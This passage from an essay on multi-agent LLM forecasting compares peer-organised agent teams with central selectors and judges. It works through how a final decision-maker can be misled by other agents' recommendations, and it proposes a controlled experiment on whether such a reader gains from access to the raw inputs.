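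The AIA Forecaster reverses the order by having its supervisor examine the disagreements before the system decides whether to trust the result. This takes more computation, but it lets the system use the supervisor's findings in that decision.

### Evidence for peer groups

Some groups do well when agents organise the work themselves. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, Zou (2026) let teams learn from earlier collaborations how to assign roles, take turns and share information. The teams trained on 15 mathematics problems and 25 graduate-level knowledge questions, then applied the strategies unchanged to new benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics and physics benchmarks.

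| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Strongest member alone | 48.8 |
| Strongest member with the team's computation | 58.7 |
| Perfect choice among members' separate answers | 59.0 |
| Self-organising team | 66.7 |

Extra computation would account for 9.9 points of the team's 17.9-point lead over its strongest member, which leaves eight points. The team also beat the limit that Chen describes, a perfect choice among the members' answers, so it must have solved problems that no member solved alone. This is unusually strong evidence for collaboration, and it shows that a fixed central reader isn't the only way to exceed the limits of a vote.

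The gains varied between benchmarks. Zou measured how well a team could tell correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning, which psychologists call demonstrability. Demonstrability had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the team's improvement over its strongest member, but eight benchmarks are a small sample for estimating a correlation. The results may carry over better to mathematical questions than to forecasts, because agents can often check a step in a proof but can't check a probability against an event that hasn't happened.

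Agora-Opt, a system with several agent teams, is a more direct counterexample to central selection because peer debate between its teams beat a central selector. The selector scored 52% and 59%, while the stronger team alone scored 63%. A selector can do worse than the best team if it sometimes picks the weaker team's answer, just as the AIA supervisor that had to choose one forecast did worse than the mean.

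Results in earlier sections were also mixed for final readers with access to the question. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test, the mixture-of-agents aggregator did worse than a vote using the same number of tokens. In the study by Hou and colleagues, the group with an integrator ranked patients less accurately than a single model that read only the record.

### Why access may not be enough

Extra messages can't hurt an ideal reader, but a real one may follow a bad argument even when the evidence against it is in the same prompt. Suppose a final decision-maker would be right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions from the raw inputs alone, and the other agents' recommendation is right on 70. They overlap like this:

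| | Recommendation right | Recommendation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reader right alone | 62 | 18 |
| Reader wrong alone | 8 | 12 |

If the reader adopts the recommendation half the time when the two differ, it gains four correct answers and loses nine, so its accuracy falls from 80% to 75%. Because 18 of the differing recommendations are harmful and only eight are helpful, the reader must be 2.25 times as likely to accept a helpful one as a harmful one to break even. A reader that is stronger relative to its advisers has to be more selective.

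The evidence on persuasion suggests this may be difficult. In the experiments by Batra and colleagues, a peer's reasoning swayed agents more than its bare answer did. The AIA supervisor without search gave too much weight to outliers. A message can also direct a reader's attention. If ten agents discuss a patient's heart, the reader may look for evidence about the heart and overlook a kidney test in the same record.

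As a possible safeguard, the final decision-maker could record its own forecast before it reads any messages. This would preserve an independent judgment and show how much the messages changed the forecast. But in Qian's experiment, a model became much more confident in its answer once the prompt contained that answer, so a decision-maker that records a forecast first may resist good corrections as well as bad ones.

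Another safeguard is to require evidence instead of conclusions. In the central bank example, "the meeting is now in April" is useful because the reader can check it, while "a cut is very unlikely" is harder to check and may influence the reader only because it sounds confident. A program can verify that a quotation appears in the source, as in the collaborative debates described earlier, but a genuine quotation can still be misleading or irrelevant.

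### How to test access to the raw inputs

A clean experiment would keep the model, the questions and the agents' messages the same, and change only what the final decision-maker reads. It needs five conditions:

| Condition | Raw inputs | Other agents' messages |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Not read | Only the probabilities, combined by a formula |
| Single agent | Read | None |
| Judge | Not read | Read |
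| Full access | Read | Read |
| Placebo | Read | Messages about another question |

Comparing full access with the judge would measure how much the inputs help. Comparing full access with the single agent would measure how much the messages help, provided the single agent can use as many tokens as the whole group. The average would show whether a final reader is needed. The placebo would show whether any gain comes from the content of the messages or just from a longer prompt and another attempt.

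The conditions should also share the same fallback rule and final calibration. Otherwise either one could explain a difference between conditions, as it could in the comparison of AIA supervisors. If the final decision-maker can search, the other conditions need access to the same sources. Using questions that haven't resolved yet would prevent it from finding the outcome.

To measure persuasion, the experimenters could add a false but plausible claim to some messages, keep the evidence against it in the raw inputs, and count how often the reader accepts the claim. They would do the same with true claims that the reader had missed. The useful measure is the difference between the two acceptance rates, because a reader could reject most false claims simply by rejecting most claims.

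Such a test would need about 35,000 questions to detect a Brier score improvement as small as the AIA supervisor's 0.0015 if the change in score had a standard deviation of 0.10 across questions, or about 8,700 if the standard deviation were 0.05. An improvement that small might still matter to an investor who makes thousands of forecasts, but it would rarely justify paying for another agent for a single decision.
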